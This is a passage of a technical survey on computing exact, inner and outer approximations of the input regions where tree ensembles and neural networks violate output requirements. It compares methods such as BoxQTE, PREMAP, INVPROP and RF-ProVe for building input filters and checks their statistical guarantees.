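BoxQTE can stop at any time and still give reliable limits on how common violations are. Let T be the volume of the domain and L the volume found so far in which the model's confidence is too low to count. Let C be the volume of the confident cells that BoxQTE has fully examined, and U the violating volume found in them. The share of confident inputs that meet the requirement then lies between

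(C − U) / (T − L) and (T − L − U) / (T − L)

The lower limit assumes that everything unexamined violates the requirement, and the upper limit assumes that none of it does.

The same calculation works for the requirement y < 3, which does not depend on confidence and for which L is 0. Suppose a run has examined every cell except (4,8]×(6,8], the arm of the L-shaped region. It has covered 92 units and found 12 violating ones, so the harmless share is between 80% and 88%. The true value is 80%. A filter built on this run would have to block the 8 unexamined units as well as the 12 violating ones.

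BoxQTE examines large cells first because doing so narrows the limits fastest. In one test, the gap between the limits after 250 seconds was 0.014 with this rule and 0.605 without it.

### Repeated halving with verification

The competing method needs no knowledge of cells. Zhao and colleagues adapted it from DeepGemini and FairQuant, two fairness tools for neural networks, and call their version CegarQuant. It works with any model that has a verifier:

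1. Start with the whole domain as the only box in a queue.
2. Take a box from the queue and ask the verifier whether it contains a violating input.
3. If it doesn't, mark the box as harmless. If it does, split it in two and put both parts in the queue.
4. Continue until no box allows another split or the time runs out.

The remainder is the set of inputs that the method has not marked as harmless. It is always an outer approximation of the violating set, because the method removes a box only after the verifier has proved that the box contains no violating input. Blocking the remainder means allowing only the proved boxes, so if the method stops early, the filter blocks some harmless inputs but still lets no violating input through.

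Progress can be slow, however. The table shows the worked example when each split cuts a box in half and the splits alternate between a and b.

| Verifier calls | Area of the remainder | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75 | 27% |
| 85 | 42.2 | 47% |
| 223 | 25 | 80% |

The remainder never shrinks to exactly 20, because halving the range from 0 to 10 never produces a cut at 2, 4, 6 or 8. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the proved share also rose quickly at first and then levelled off, probably because each newly proved box was smaller than the ones before.

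For tree ensembles, it makes more sense to split at the trees' thresholds. In the example, seven well-chosen splits and 15 verifier calls leave only the three violating cells. For the coarse box [0,8]×[0,8], which Sato and colleagues' division procedure couldn't narrow, four splits and eight calls remove all 44 harmless units. These are the best cases, though, and a program that picks thresholds at random will usually need more calls.

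CegarQuant keeps splitting boxes even if they contain only violating inputs. A second query could prevent this by checking whether a box contains any input that meets the requirement. If the query is unsatisfiable, the whole box belongs in the filter and needs no more splits. The boxes confirmed this way would form an inner approximation of the violating region, so the method would bound the region from both sides, which CegarQuant does not do.

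### BoxQTE and halving compared

Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on XGBoost models with 50 trees of depth 3, trained on five datasets about people, such as census and credit records. They ran 25 settings with a limit of 600 seconds each. Ten settings had no tolerance, so only the sensitive attribute could change. The other 15 had a tolerance of 10% of each numerical variable's range.

| Method | Finished without tolerance (of 10) | Finished with tolerance (of 15) | Average time |
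|---|---|---|---|
| BoxQTE | 10 | 15 | 131 s |
| Halving at thresholds | 9 | 0 | 228 s |
| Halving at thresholds, then midpoints | 6 | 0 | 499 s |
| Halving at midpoints | 5 | 0 | 495 s |

BoxQTE finished all 25 settings and the best halving method finished nine. Almost all of the difference comes from the settings with tolerance. A tolerance moves the edges of the violating region away from the thresholds. In the alarm example, one edge lies at a = 4.5, where neither tree has a test, so splitting at thresholds can never separate the violating part of the notch from the rest. On the census data with tolerance, halving at thresholds ran out of possible splits after about 190 seconds and had proved almost nothing.

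A requirement such as y < 3 has no tolerance, so the first column is the better guide for the filters discussed so far. In that column, halving at thresholds did nearly as well as BoxQTE. Of the nine settings that both methods finished, three had no violations and took less than 0.1 seconds, and each method was faster on three of the other six. Halving therefore seems a reasonable choice for an output limit, especially since its results are safe to use even when it doesn't finish.

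BoxQTE's speed depends on box blocking and search splitting as well as its use of cells. In 15 further tests with a confidence threshold, the full version finished every time and took 129 seconds on average. Without box blocking, it finished 12 and averaged 184 seconds. It also finished only 12 when Zhao and colleagues turned off search splitting, which divides a search into smaller ones after 100 exclusions, and it averaged 211 seconds. A simple loop that collects violating cells would also slow down, since every stored cell adds a condition for the solver.

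Exact regions also supply many examples for retraining. On the credit data, about 0.04% of possible inputs violated the fairness requirement for age. BoxQTE found the regions and drew almost a million violating inputs from them in 32 seconds. The best of four testing tools, which try inputs without looking inside the model, found 1,930 in an hour.

The results are less informative about larger models. BoxQTE's slowest run took 557 seconds, close to the time limit, and Zhao and colleagues expect the amount of computation to grow steeply because it depends on the number of cell pairs. Checking a requirement on a single output involves only single cells, so it should scale better. Zhao and colleagues report the size of the violating regions but not how many boxes describe them, so it's unclear whether a person could read the resulting filter.

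### The largest box with a certain outcome

An exact list would be shorter if each counterexample produced the largest possible box of violating inputs instead of a single cell. Research on explaining predictions offers a way to find such boxes. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input variables whose values guarantee the model's prediction, whatever the values of the others. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) extends this from exact values to ranges. Suppose a model predicts a high risk of disease for anyone aged at least 60 who weighs at least 80 kg. For a patient aged 65 who weighs 85 kg, an abductive explanation is "age 65 and weight 85 kg", which can be inflated to "age at least 60 and weight at least 80 kg".

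Their algorithm widens one variable's range at a time and keeps an extension only if a solver proves that the prediction stays the same throughout the box. The algorithm can find violating regions if the solver instead has to prove that every input in the box breaks the requirement. It then rejects any extension that contains a harmless input, whereas the boxes of Sato and colleagues can mix harmless and violating inputs.

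For tree ensembles, the range can grow from one threshold to the next, so no step size is needed. Starting from (3, 5), a can vary within (2,4] and b within (2,8], which gives the column (2,4]×(2,8]. Expanding either variable first gives the same result.

From other starting points, the order of widening changes the result. From (3, 7), widening b first gives the column again, but widening a first gives (2,8]×(6,8]. Both boxes have an area of 12, and neither can grow further. If the arm of the L extended to a = 10, the second box would have an area of 16, and a program that widened b first would miss it.

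Izza and colleagues tested the algorithm on random forests with 100 trees, trained on 38 datasets. Computing one inflated explanation took 7.11 seconds on average, and the averages for individual datasets ranged from 0.02 to 144 seconds. These times are short enough to produce hundreds of boxes for a typical model of this size.

### Most general explanations

To remove the dependence on order, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)*, search for the largest box directly. Their algorithm starts with a box that is too large and cuts it down:

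1. An optimiser proposes the largest box that contains the chosen input and satisfies all the conditions collected so far. At first there are none, so it proposes the whole domain.
2. A solver looks for an input in the box with a different prediction.
3. If there is one, the algorithm adds a condition that the box must exclude that input's cell, and returns to step 1.
4. If there is none, the proposed box is the answer.

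This is a hitting-set algorithm, because the final box has to "hit" every counterexample by excluding it in at least one variable. That box is the largest possible. Every box whose outcome is certain satisfies all the collected conditions, so the optimiser would have proposed a larger one first if it existed.

For violating regions, step 2 looks for an input that meets the requirement. The table shows one possible run for the counterexample (3, 5).

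| Proposed box | Area | Harmless input found | New condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0,10]×[0,10] | 100 | (6, 4) | a stays at or below 4 |
| [0,4]×[0,10] | 40 | (1, 4) | a stays above 2 |
| (2,4]×[0,10] | 20 | (3, 9) | b stays at or below 8 |
| (2,4]×[0,8] | 16 | (3, 1) | b stays above 2 |
| (2,4]×(2,8] | 12 | none | |

Each harmless input here differs from (3, 5) in only one leaf, so there is only one way to exclude its cell. If the solver had returned (9, 9), the new condition would have required either a or b to stay at or below 8, and the optimiser would have had to choose which. Such choices can multiply when there are many variables, and Izza and colleagues note that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of variables and the number of values they can take.

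In tests on 12 numerical datasets, with 25 predictions each and a limit of 900 seconds, random forests needed an average of about 2 to 141 rounds, depending on the dataset. With the commercial optimiser Gurobi, every run finished, and the average time was about 33 seconds. The slowest dataset, on wines, averaged 196 seconds. Another optimiser, RC2, ran out of time on some predictions in four datasets.

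The gain in size varied just as much. On one medical dataset, the average box grew from 0.39% of the domain with the order-dependent method to 4.2%, while on an iris flower dataset it hardly changed. The order-dependent method averaged less than a second on each of these datasets, so running it with several orders and keeping the largest box may often be a better use of time.

Izza and colleagues allow the largest box to be chosen either by volume or by a score based on the training data. The score multiplies together the share of recorded values that fall within the box's range for each variable. It favours boxes where real inputs are common, but it treats the variables as independent, so for the house-price model it could still favour a box full of houses whose areas don't add up.

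### An exact list of large boxes

The loop could use boxes grown by either method instead of single cells. After each counterexample, the program would store the largest box of violating inputs around it, then search outside all stored boxes. In the worked example, the first counterexample, (3, 5), gives the column. The next must lie in the arm, and the largest box around it is (2,8]×(6,8]. The two boxes overlap, which is harmless in a filter, and their union is exactly the violating set.

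As with the boxes of Sato and colleagues, a complete list for a requirement on the output alone never needs more boxes than there are violating cells, and it may need far fewer. Izza and colleagues explain individual predictions and don't build complete lists, so we don't know how much shorter the list would be for a real model.

Finding exact regions is probably impractical for now in models with hundreds of inputs. Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, report that the leading method for tree ensembles needed more than 3,000 seconds on average to find one ordinary abductive explanation, without ranges, for a prediction about an image of a handwritten digit. They propose replacing the trees with a weighted list of if-then rules and letting the developer set the number of rules in advance. Explanations then took about 1,000 seconds for the more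 accurate models and 25 seconds for the less accurate ones. Like trees, these rules compare one variable at a time with a number, so the domain still divides into boxes with constant output, and the same methods for finding exact regions apply.

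## Neural networks: bounding the violating set from inside and outside

The growth and division steps of Sato and colleagues also work for neural networks with a suitable verifier, because the steps only require checking whether a given box contains a violating input. But boxes usually fit a network's violating set much less well than a tree ensemble's, so several methods for networks use regions with slanted sides.

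A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies a function to the result. The methods here mainly deal with ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. A unit is on if the input to its ReLU is positive and off otherwise.

As long as no unit switches on or off, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The domain therefore divides into flat-sided pieces, each with its own linear formula. A linear requirement such as y < 3 cuts a piece along a flat boundary. The violating set is therefore a union of polytopes, which are bounded regions whose flat sides can be at any angle. A box is a polytope whose sides are all parallel to the axes.

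### Boxes around slanted sides

Suppose a network takes inputs a and b, each from 0 to 10, and computes y = ReLU(a + b − 13). If the requirement is y < 2, the violating set is the triangle where a + b ≥ 15, which has area 12.5. Growing a box from the counterexample (9, 9) in steps of 1 produces [5,10]×[5,10], which has area 25 and a purity of 50%. The division procedure can't improve this box, because growth recorded no harmless strip inside it.

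Several boxes arranged like a staircase fit better. With k columns of equal width, the purity is k/(k + 1), so reaching 90% takes nine boxes. The fit gets much worse with more inputs. If a slanted side cuts off a corner in the same way with s inputs, the smallest box around that corner has a purity of 1/s!, which is 17% for three inputs and 0.02% for seven.

The outer loop may also never end, even if the requirement concerns only the output. With a tree ensemble, the loop always ends for such a requirement. For example, a network that computes y = −ReLU(a − b) − ReLU(b − a) outputs 0 where a = b and a negative number everywhere else. If the requirement is y < 0, the violating set is the diagonal a = b, which the loop can only collect one point at a time. A trained network is unlikely to have such a thin violating set, but it is possible.

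A filter can avoid the poor fit by storing the slanted side as the condition a + b ≥ 15, which describes the triangle exactly and takes one addition and one comparison to check. Marzari and colleagues still prefer boxes because unions of regions with slanted sides take more computation and are often harder to interpret.

### Exact regions and #P-hardness

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that produce them. If a requirement concerns the output alone, the violating set is the preimage of the forbidden outputs. Matoba and Fleuret computed such sets exactly in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020). Their method splits the domain into pieces on which the network is linear. On each piece, the requirement becomes a linear condition on the input, so the violating inputs form a polytope that the method can compute exactly. A filter built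 from all these polytopes blocks every violating input and no others.

The obstacle is the number of pieces, since n units have 2ⁿ on-off patterns. Marzari and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that computing the exact preimage is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P hard"). The class #P covers problems of counting solutions, whereas NP covers problems of deciding whether a solution exists. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P.

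For ReLU networks, deciding whether any violating input exists is NP-complete, and finding all of them is probably harder. Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. For example, making every variable true satisfies any list of conditions of the form "p or q", but no known method can always count the solutions quickly.

Hardness results concern the worst case, and small networks can be manageable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, ran the exact method on a network with two inputs that assigns a position to one of four parking lots. It took 3,175 seconds on average and returned 13 polytopes per lot, while their approximate method took about one second. This gap probably overstates the difficulty of the problem. The network has a single layer of 20 units, and 20 lines divide a plane into at most 211 pieces, so the exact method spent at least 15 seconds per piece.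 A better implementation could probably run much faster.

The exact method averaged 6,363 seconds and 131 polytopes on nine aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 21 units each. It could not handle controllers with two layers of 64 units.

### Replacing each unit with two lines

The approximate methods avoid listing pieces by using linear relaxation. If a unit receives numbers z between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0, its output satisfies

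αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The unit's bent curve lies between these two straight lines. A unit that is always on or always off needs no relaxation, because its curve is already straight.

For example, a network with one input x between −1 and 1 computes y = ReLU(x) − 0.5, and the requirement forbids y ≥ 0. The violating set is [0.5, 1]. Since l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is 0.5x + 0.5. The table shows the region where each line minus 0.5 is at least 0.

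| Line used for ReLU(x) | Resulting region | Type |
|---|---|---|
| upper line, 0.5x + 0.5 | [0, 1] | outer approximation |
| lower line with slope 1 | [0.5, 1] | exact |
| lower line with slope 0.5 | only x = 1 | inner approximation |
| lower line with slope 0 | empty | inner approximation |

The upper line never underestimates the output, so its region contains every violating input. The lower line never overestimates the output, so its region contains only violating inputs. This holds for any slope of the lower line, though a poor slope makes the region smaller.

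Splitting the domain at x = 0 makes both bounds exact. On [−1, 0] the unit is off and y is −0.5, so there are no violations. On [0, 1] the unit is on, y equals x − 0.5, and the violating set is [0.5, 1].

Slope 1 would have been enough for the inner region in this case, but a network with a second unit can need a split. The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5 has two violating ranges, [−1, −0.5] and [0.5, 1]. Slopes of 1 and 0 for the two units give the right-hand range, and slopes of 0 and 1 give the left-hand one, but no choice gives both. The upper lines add up to 1 everywhere, so the outer region is the whole domain. Both units switch at x = 0, so a single split there again makes the inner and outer regions exact.

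If the network has several layers, the program works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with its upper or lower line until only the input variables remain. When a unit's value has a negative weight, the program uses the unit's upper line for the lower bound and its lower line for the upper bound. This gives two linear functions of the input that bound the output from below and above. The lines fit less closely when l and u are far apart, and the errors add up through the layers, so a large domain usually needs many splits.

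### How PREMAP works

Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, built a method around inner approximations. PREMAP extends it to outer ones. It works as follows:

1. Treat the whole domain as one subregion.
2. Compute the linear bounds over the subregion. Each linear condition on the output gives one flat side, and these sides together with the subregion's own limits form a polytope.
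3. Draw random points in the subregion and use them to estimate the polytope's volume. Adjust the slopes to make an inner polytope larger or an outer one smaller.
4. Give the subregion a priority equal to the estimated volume between its polytope and the true set.
5. Split the subregion with the highest priority in two, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for each half.
6. Stop when the total estimated volume reaches a target, such as 90% of the true set's for an inner approximation or 110% for an outer one, or when the number of rounds reaches a limit. The union of the polytopes is the result.

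In step 3, PREMAP gives each point a score that rises smoothly as the point gets closer to satisfying the polytope's conditions. Counting the points inside the polytope wouldn't show which way to adjust the slopes, because a tiny change of slope usually leaves the count the same. The score also helps early on, when an inner polytope is often empty and every count is zero.

There are two ways to split a subregion. Input splitting halves the range of one variable. PREMAP tries every variable and keeps the one with the best smoothed volume. This works well for a handful of inputs but takes too much memory and time for hundreds. ReLU splitting separates the inputs that switch a chosen unit on from those that switch it off, so the unit needs no relaxation in either part. PREMAP chooses the unit that divides the sample points most evenly.

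The random points only guide the search. The polytopes come from bounds that hold for every input in a subregion, so an inner approximation stays inside the true set and an outer one contains it, even if the program stops early. But the reported share of the true set is only an estimate.

### Results for controllers and images

An outer approximation with 110% of the true set's volume has a purity of 1/1.1, or 91%, and one with 125% has a purity of 80%. Zhang and colleagues set volume targets of 90% for the inner approximation and 110% for the outer one on the parking and aircraft networks. They used 75% and 125% for three controllers that balance a pole, land a spacecraft or guide one aircraft towards another. The table shows their results with input splitting, averaged for the parking and aircraft networks and for the widest input ranges tested on the controllers.

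| Network | Inputs | Inner: polytopes, time | Outer: polytopes, time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2 | 4, 1.1 s | 4, 1.1 s |
| Aircraft avoidance | 4 (one fixed) | 15, 10.8 s | 1, 1.0 s |
| Pole balancing | 4 | 66, 31 s | 22, 11 s |
| Spacecraft landing | 8 | 97, 76 s | 90, 72 s |
| Aircraft rejoining | 8 | 677, 590 s | 43, 42 s |

PREMAP reached every target, and the outer approximations mostly needed fewer polytopes than the inner ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that each subregion's boundaries already help enclose the true set from outside, whereas an inner polytope must fit within the true set on every side.

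If the spacecraft must not fire its main engine in some situation, a filter can block the outer approximation of the inputs that lead to this action. If firing the engine is the only safe action, the filter can admit only the inner approximation. At 75% coverage, this needlessly blocks a quarter of the safe inputs.

Zhang and colleagues used ReLU splitting on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They took one image, allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and looked for the changed images that the network still classifies correctly. After 366 seconds, the inner approximation covered an estimated 75% of these images with 563 polytopes. An earlier version reached only 17%. The improvement came from using the on/off state of each split unit to compute the bounds for the rest of the network.

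Larger changes to a few pixels were harder for PREMAP to handle. When the pixels of a 3 × 3 patch in the centre could take any value, it covered an estimated 100% of the correctly classified images in under 3 seconds. With a 4 × 4 patch, it covered 43% after more than 8 minutes. An estimate of 100% doesn't prove that every image with a changed patch is safe, since the samples can miss a small gap. A missed gap doesn't matter for an allow-list, which blocks everything outside the polytopes.

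### Using the forbidden output to tighten the bounds

PREMAP bounds each unit over all inputs in a subregion, including those that clearly meet the requirement. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, which bounds the units only over inputs that could still produce a forbidden output. In the example y = ReLU(x) − 0.5, the upper line first rules out x < 0. On the remaining range [0, 1] the unit is always on, so y = x − 0.5, and a second round gives the exact violating set x ≥ 0.5 without a split.

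INVPROP produces outer approximations. For each side of the region, it picks a direction and calculates how far the violating set can extend that way. If the exact limit is too hard to find, a limit farther out is still safe because the region still contains the whole violating set. Using both directions along each input axis gives a box, which a filter can store directly. Adding slanted directions gives a closer fit.

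Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on a simple moving object with two inputs, position and velocity, by using it to find which states lead to an obstacle ten steps later. With 40 directions, INVPROP took 18 seconds to compute a region with 1.46 times the volume of the true set, or a purity of 68%. The previous method took 43 seconds, and its region was about 4,000 times too large.

For a quadrotor drone with six inputs, INVPROP bounded the three position variables with a box of volume 0.0000249, compared with 0.064 for the previous method's best setting. (The text says the new box is 257 times smaller, but these volumes differ by a factor of about 2,570.)

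A single region of this kind is always convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so it can't leave out a harmless gap between two violating areas. In the two-unit example above, the only convex region that contains both violating ranges is the whole domain, however tight the bounds are. Kotha and colleagues had this problem with a two-input network trained to recognise unfamiliar data. Their single region for the inputs the network accepts as familiar was 4.39 times as large as the true region. Dividing the domain into four quadrants reduced this ratio to 1.14 and raised the time from 4 to 12 seconds.

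Kotha et al. also used INVPROP to speed up proofs about an object-detection network with 8,112 inputs, but this didn't produce a region. They expect the method to work best with boxes when there are many inputs. Computation grows with the square of the number of layers if INVPROP tightens every layer.

Zhang and colleagues later compared PREMAP with an updated version of INVPROP that also splits the domain. For the spacecraft controller, PREMAP's outer approximation was 1.25 times the true volume after 50 seconds, while INVPROP's was 1.38 times after 358 seconds. For pole balancing, INVPROP was tighter, at 1.12 times against 1.24, but took 225 seconds instead of 6. Choosing splits carefully seems to matter more than tightening the bounds on each piece, and Zhang and colleagues suggest combining the two.

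### Tracing unsafe outputs back to the input

Koller and colleagues compute an outer approximation by describing the inputs and outputs with the same hidden variables. Each set is a zonotope, which is a centre plus fixed directions, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. As a zonotope passes through the network, the original factors stay the same, and each relaxed unit adds a new factor for its approximation error.

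In the one-unit example, let x = β₁. The gap between the two lines for the unit becomes a second factor, β₂, so that

y = 0.5β₁ − 0.25 + 0.25β₂

The output can reach 0 only if 0.5β₁ − 0.25 + 0.25 ≥ 0, which means x ≥ 0. This calculation sets β₂ to 1, the value that makes a violation easiest, so it can't exclude a real violating input. In the same way, the general proof sets the error factors to their most permissive values for each forbidden output condition and turns what remains into a condition on the input factors. Repeating the calculation on [0, 1] gives x ≥ 0.5, as with INVPROP.

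The zonotope method handles all the output conditions in one matrix calculation, while INVPROP optimises each direction separately. Koller and colleagues use the zonotope method inside a verifier that splits the input set, shrinks each part and discards those it proves safe. Shrinking reduced the average number of parts by 60% on aircraft networks with five inputs and by 65% on networks that classify sentences. On one set of networks with two inputs, however, shrinking removed few parts and doubled the average running time.

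The verifier stops at the first counterexample, so it never outputs a complete violating region. It could output one if it continued through the whole domain, as CegarQuant does, and kept every part it had not proved safe. The verifier already stores its parts as boxes, with limits calculated by a fast approximation. In a test on 45 aircraft problems, exact limits reduced the average number of parts only from 277.6 to 277.0 but raised the time from 1 second to 823 seconds.

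### Better splits in PREMAP2

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, improved PREMAP's ReLU splitting in a version called PREMAP2. It mainly splits on the unit whose relaxation adds the most error to the final bounds, rather than the unit that divides the samples evenly. It also draws new samples when a subregion has too few left, and skips the computationally intensive optimisation when a subregion clearly needs no more work. In tests that switched off one improvement at a time, the new choice of units helped the most.

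PREMAP2 is much faster than PREMAP when both use ReLU splitting. For the spacecraft controller, PREMAP's inner approximation covered 49% of the true set after 10 minutes, while PREMAP2's covered 75% after 30 seconds. For the aircraft-rejoining controller, PREMAP2 computed an outer approximation in 2 seconds, while PREMAP took 221.

But ReLU splitting isn't always the best choice for such small inputs. For the aircraft-rejoining controller, PREMAP2's inner approximation covered only 47% after 10 minutes. The original PREMAP reached 75% on the same input ranges in about 3 minutes with input splitting, although on different hardware. For a model with eight inputs, it's probably worth trying both kinds of splitting.

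PREMAP2 helps more with images. Björklund and colleagues placed patches of up to 6 × 6 pixels, in any colours, on photographs of traffic signs. For convolutional networks, the standard design for images, PREMAP's inner approximation reached the 90% target within 10 minutes in 36% of cases, and PREMAP2's did so in 70%. Most of the failures involve cases that are hard because the first layer alone has 28,800 units.

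PREMAP2 can also weight each sample so that the search concentrates on inputs that are common in practice, whereas plain volume counts impossible houses as much as real ones. But weighting makes the estimates less precise. In a test on income data, a set of weighted samples gave only as much information as an unweighted set 4% to 7% of its size. The weights affect only the search and the volume estimates, so they can't cause leaks.

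### Many inputs, small domains

The table lists what each method does when it computes the preimage of the forbidden outputs and a filter blocks the result. The last column gives the largest number of inputs for which the method's developers showed a region. For the exact method, that number comes from Zhang and colleagues instead.

| Method | Region | Errors of the filter | Most inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
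| Exact preimage | exact | none | 4, one of them fixed |
| INVPROP | outer | needless blocks | 6, with limits on 3 |
| Zonotope method | outer | needless blocks | 2, as an illustration |
| PREMAP | inner or outer | leaks or needless blocks | 784 |
| PREMAP2 | inner or outer | leaks or needless blocks | 3,072 |

In the image experiments, each domain contains only variations of a single picture, so the result does not apply to other pictures. A colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, but a 6 × 6 patch changes only 108 of them. The digit experiments varied all 784 pixels, but only slightly. A filter for a camera would need a region for every image that might arrive, and computing each region takes seconds or minutes.

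Volume is also a poor measure of an approximation's usefulness with so many inputs. Raising the permitted change per pixel from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of a 784-pixel domain by about 10⁵². Björklund and colleagues point out that most random changes to a picture don't alter the predicted class. The correctly classified images therefore often fill nearly the whole domain. The domain itself then counts as an outer approximation of them that meets the 110% target, even though it excludes no misclassified images. An inner approximation is more useful because it can serve as an allow-list, but one that covers 90% of the correctly classified images by volume could still block most of the images that a camera actually produces.

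The results for controllers are closer to what a filter requires, because each computation covers a range of physical states the system may encounter, such as a spacecraft's possible heights and speeds. Even so, the tests covered only part of each controller's possible states.

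## Regions with statistical guarantees

When a verifier is too slow, sampling methods can estimate how much of a region violates the requirement by running the model on random inputs. They don't need a formula for the model, so they work for tree ensembles, neural networks and models that no verifier can handle. They also run the deployed software, so their results include the effects of its rounding errors. But a finite sample can't rule out a small group of exceptions, so a filter built this way can let through some inputs that violate the requirement and block some that satisfy it.

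### Sampling and splitting in ε-ProVe

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents ε-ProVe, which works like repeated halving but tests random inputs instead of using the verifier. It draws a few thousand inputs from a box and runs the model on each. If every output meets the requirement, it labels the box safe, and if every output violates it, unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box and tests both parts the same way, until the parts are too small to split again.

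For one network with two inputs, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to find safe boxes covering 78.5% of the domain. An exact method took 234 minutes to find the true figure, 79.1%. On another small network, Marzari and colleagues used an exact method to check all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had labeled safe. Only two contained any violating inputs, which filled less than 0.05% of each of those two boxes.

The drawback of ε-ProVe is that it can return thousands of boxes. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network, it returned 2,462 safe boxes even with its best splitting rule, and more than 22,000 when the variable to split was chosen at random.

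### How RF-ProVe works

RF-ProVe, a later method from the same group, aims for fewer boxes by growing many small decision trees instead of splitting the domain once. The trees are only a tool for proposing boxes, and the model under test can be of any kind. To find violating inputs, RF-ProVe works as follows:

1. Draw 20,000 random inputs from the domain, run the model on each, and label it violating or harmless.
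2. Train a set of decision trees to predict the labels. Each tree gets its own random selection of the labelled inputs, so the trees split the domain in different places.
3. Take the leaves of one tree that contain only violating examples. Each leaf is a box.
4. Draw n new random inputs from each box and run the model on them. Keep the box if all n violate the requirement, and discard it otherwise.
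5. Remove any box that lies wholly inside another, and estimate the coverage of the boxes kept so far. If it is below the target, return to step 3 with the next tree.

RF-ProVe collects boxes from all the trees instead of combining their predictions, so one tree can cover a part of the violating set that another missed. Marzari and colleagues limit the trees to a depth of five, so each box has at most five bounds apart from the edges of the domain and is fairly easy to read even when the model has many inputs.

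Step 4 matters because a leaf with only a few examples can look pure by chance. On a network that steers one aircraft towards another, this step reduced the harmless share of the returned region from 3.43% to 0.3% and the number of boxes from 308 to 136, but increased the running time from 39 to 66 seconds.

### The number of samples per box

Suppose the purity of a box is p, and p is below the target R. A random input from the box violates the requirement with probability p, so n independent inputs all violate it with probability pⁿ, which is less than Rⁿ. To keep the chance of accepting such a box below δ, it is enough that

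Rⁿ ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln δ / ln R

The inequality changes direction because ln R is negative. Marzari and colleagues choose R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, which gives

n = −6.908 / −0.005013 ≈ 1,378.1

or 1,379 samples after rounding up. The formula follows from a 1942 result by the statistician S. S. Wilks.

The number of input variables doesn't appear in the formula, so a box with a thousand inputs needs no more samples than a box with two. Increasing confidence by reducing δ to one in a million only doubles n, to 2,757. Raising the purity R to 0.9995 increases n much more, to about 13,800 at the original δ, and no finite number of samples is enough for R = 1.

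The test often rejects boxes that meet the purity target. In the worked example, suppose a tree places the right-hand edge of the column at 4.01 instead of 4. The leaf [2,4.01]×[2,8] then has an area of 12.06, of which 0.04 is harmless, so its purity is 99.7%, which is above the target. RF-ProVe would still almost always discard the leaf, because the chance that all 1,379 samples miss the harmless part is only about 1%. A box needs a purity of about 99.95% to have an even chance of passing.

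This strictness is misplaced for a block-list, because discarding a box in which 99.7% of inputs violate the requirement avoids blocking a few safe inputs but lets through all the violating ones, unless another tree's box covers them.

### Confidence for one box and for all boxes

The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately. Marzari and colleagues write that the amount of resampling depends on the number of candidate boxes, but their algorithm uses the formula above for every box. Their total of under 1.5 million samples for 1,024 boxes is also consistent with 1,379 samples per box, which gives about 1.41 million. If all 1,024 candidates had a purity just below 99.5%, the chance that at least one passed could be as high as 64%.

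Dividing δ by the number of boxes corrects this:

n = ln(0.001 / 1,024) / ln 0.995 ≈ 2,761

The total is then about 2.83 million samples, twice as many as before. Resampling added 27 seconds to the run on the aircraft-steering network, so the correction would probably add about half a minute. Leaving the correction out does little harm, because 1,379 samples per box still give 99.9% confidence that all 1,024 boxes have a purity of at least 99.0%.

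ε-ProVe has a correction of this kind, and its 3,500 samples per box are enough for more than 40,000 boxes. Its theorem counts only the boxes it returns, but the count should include every box tested, because each test is another chance for a bad box to pass.

RF-ProVe's guarantee has two other, less obvious gaps. The first is in step 4, where RF-ProVe accepts a leaf without drawing new samples if the leaf already contains n training examples. But the tree drew the leaf's borders around those examples because they were violating, so they aren't an independent test. Always drawing new samples would close this gap.

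The second concerns overlapping boxes. The proof that the whole region has a purity of at least R adds up the boxes' volumes, which is correct only if the boxes don't overlap, and boxes from different trees often do. Suppose ten boxes share the same violating core, and each also has its own harmless sliver that makes up 0.5% of the box's volume. The combined region is then only about 95% pure. In the published tests, the harmless share of the whole region stayed at or below 0.3%, so overlap doesn't seem to have been much of a problem there. Developers can check the combined region's purity directly by sampling from it.

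### The weaker guarantee on coverage

In a block-list, high purity limits needless blocks, while high coverage limits leaks. RF-ProVe's theory is much weaker on coverage. It assumes that the violating set consists of boxes, each at least k grid steps wide in every variable. With N input variables, the guaranteed coverage is then

((k − 2) / k)^N

The theorem allows for losing up to one grid step at each end of a box in each variable, and the fractions that remain are multiplied together. With k = 10 and eight inputs, the bound is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. At depth five, a grid step is 1/32 of each variable's range, so k can't exceed 32 and the bound for eight inputs can't exceed 60%.

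Even that bound doesn't apply to the experiments. The theorem requires enough training examples to put about n in every grid cell. With eight inputs there are 32⁸ cells, or about 10¹², so it would take more than 10¹⁵ examples, but the experiments used 20,000.

The reported coverage of 75% to 90% is therefore an estimate from random samples. RF-ProVe draws random inputs, runs the model on them, and counts how many of the violating ones fall inside its boxes. With 10,000 inputs, the estimate is accurate if violations are common. If violations fill only 1% of the domain, the sample contains about 100 of them, and a measured coverage of 90% is consistent with a true coverage of about 83% to 94%. RF-ProVe also repeats the estimate after each tree and stops the first time it reaches the target, which makes an overestimate more likely. Measuring coverage on a new sample after the last tree would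 remove this bias.

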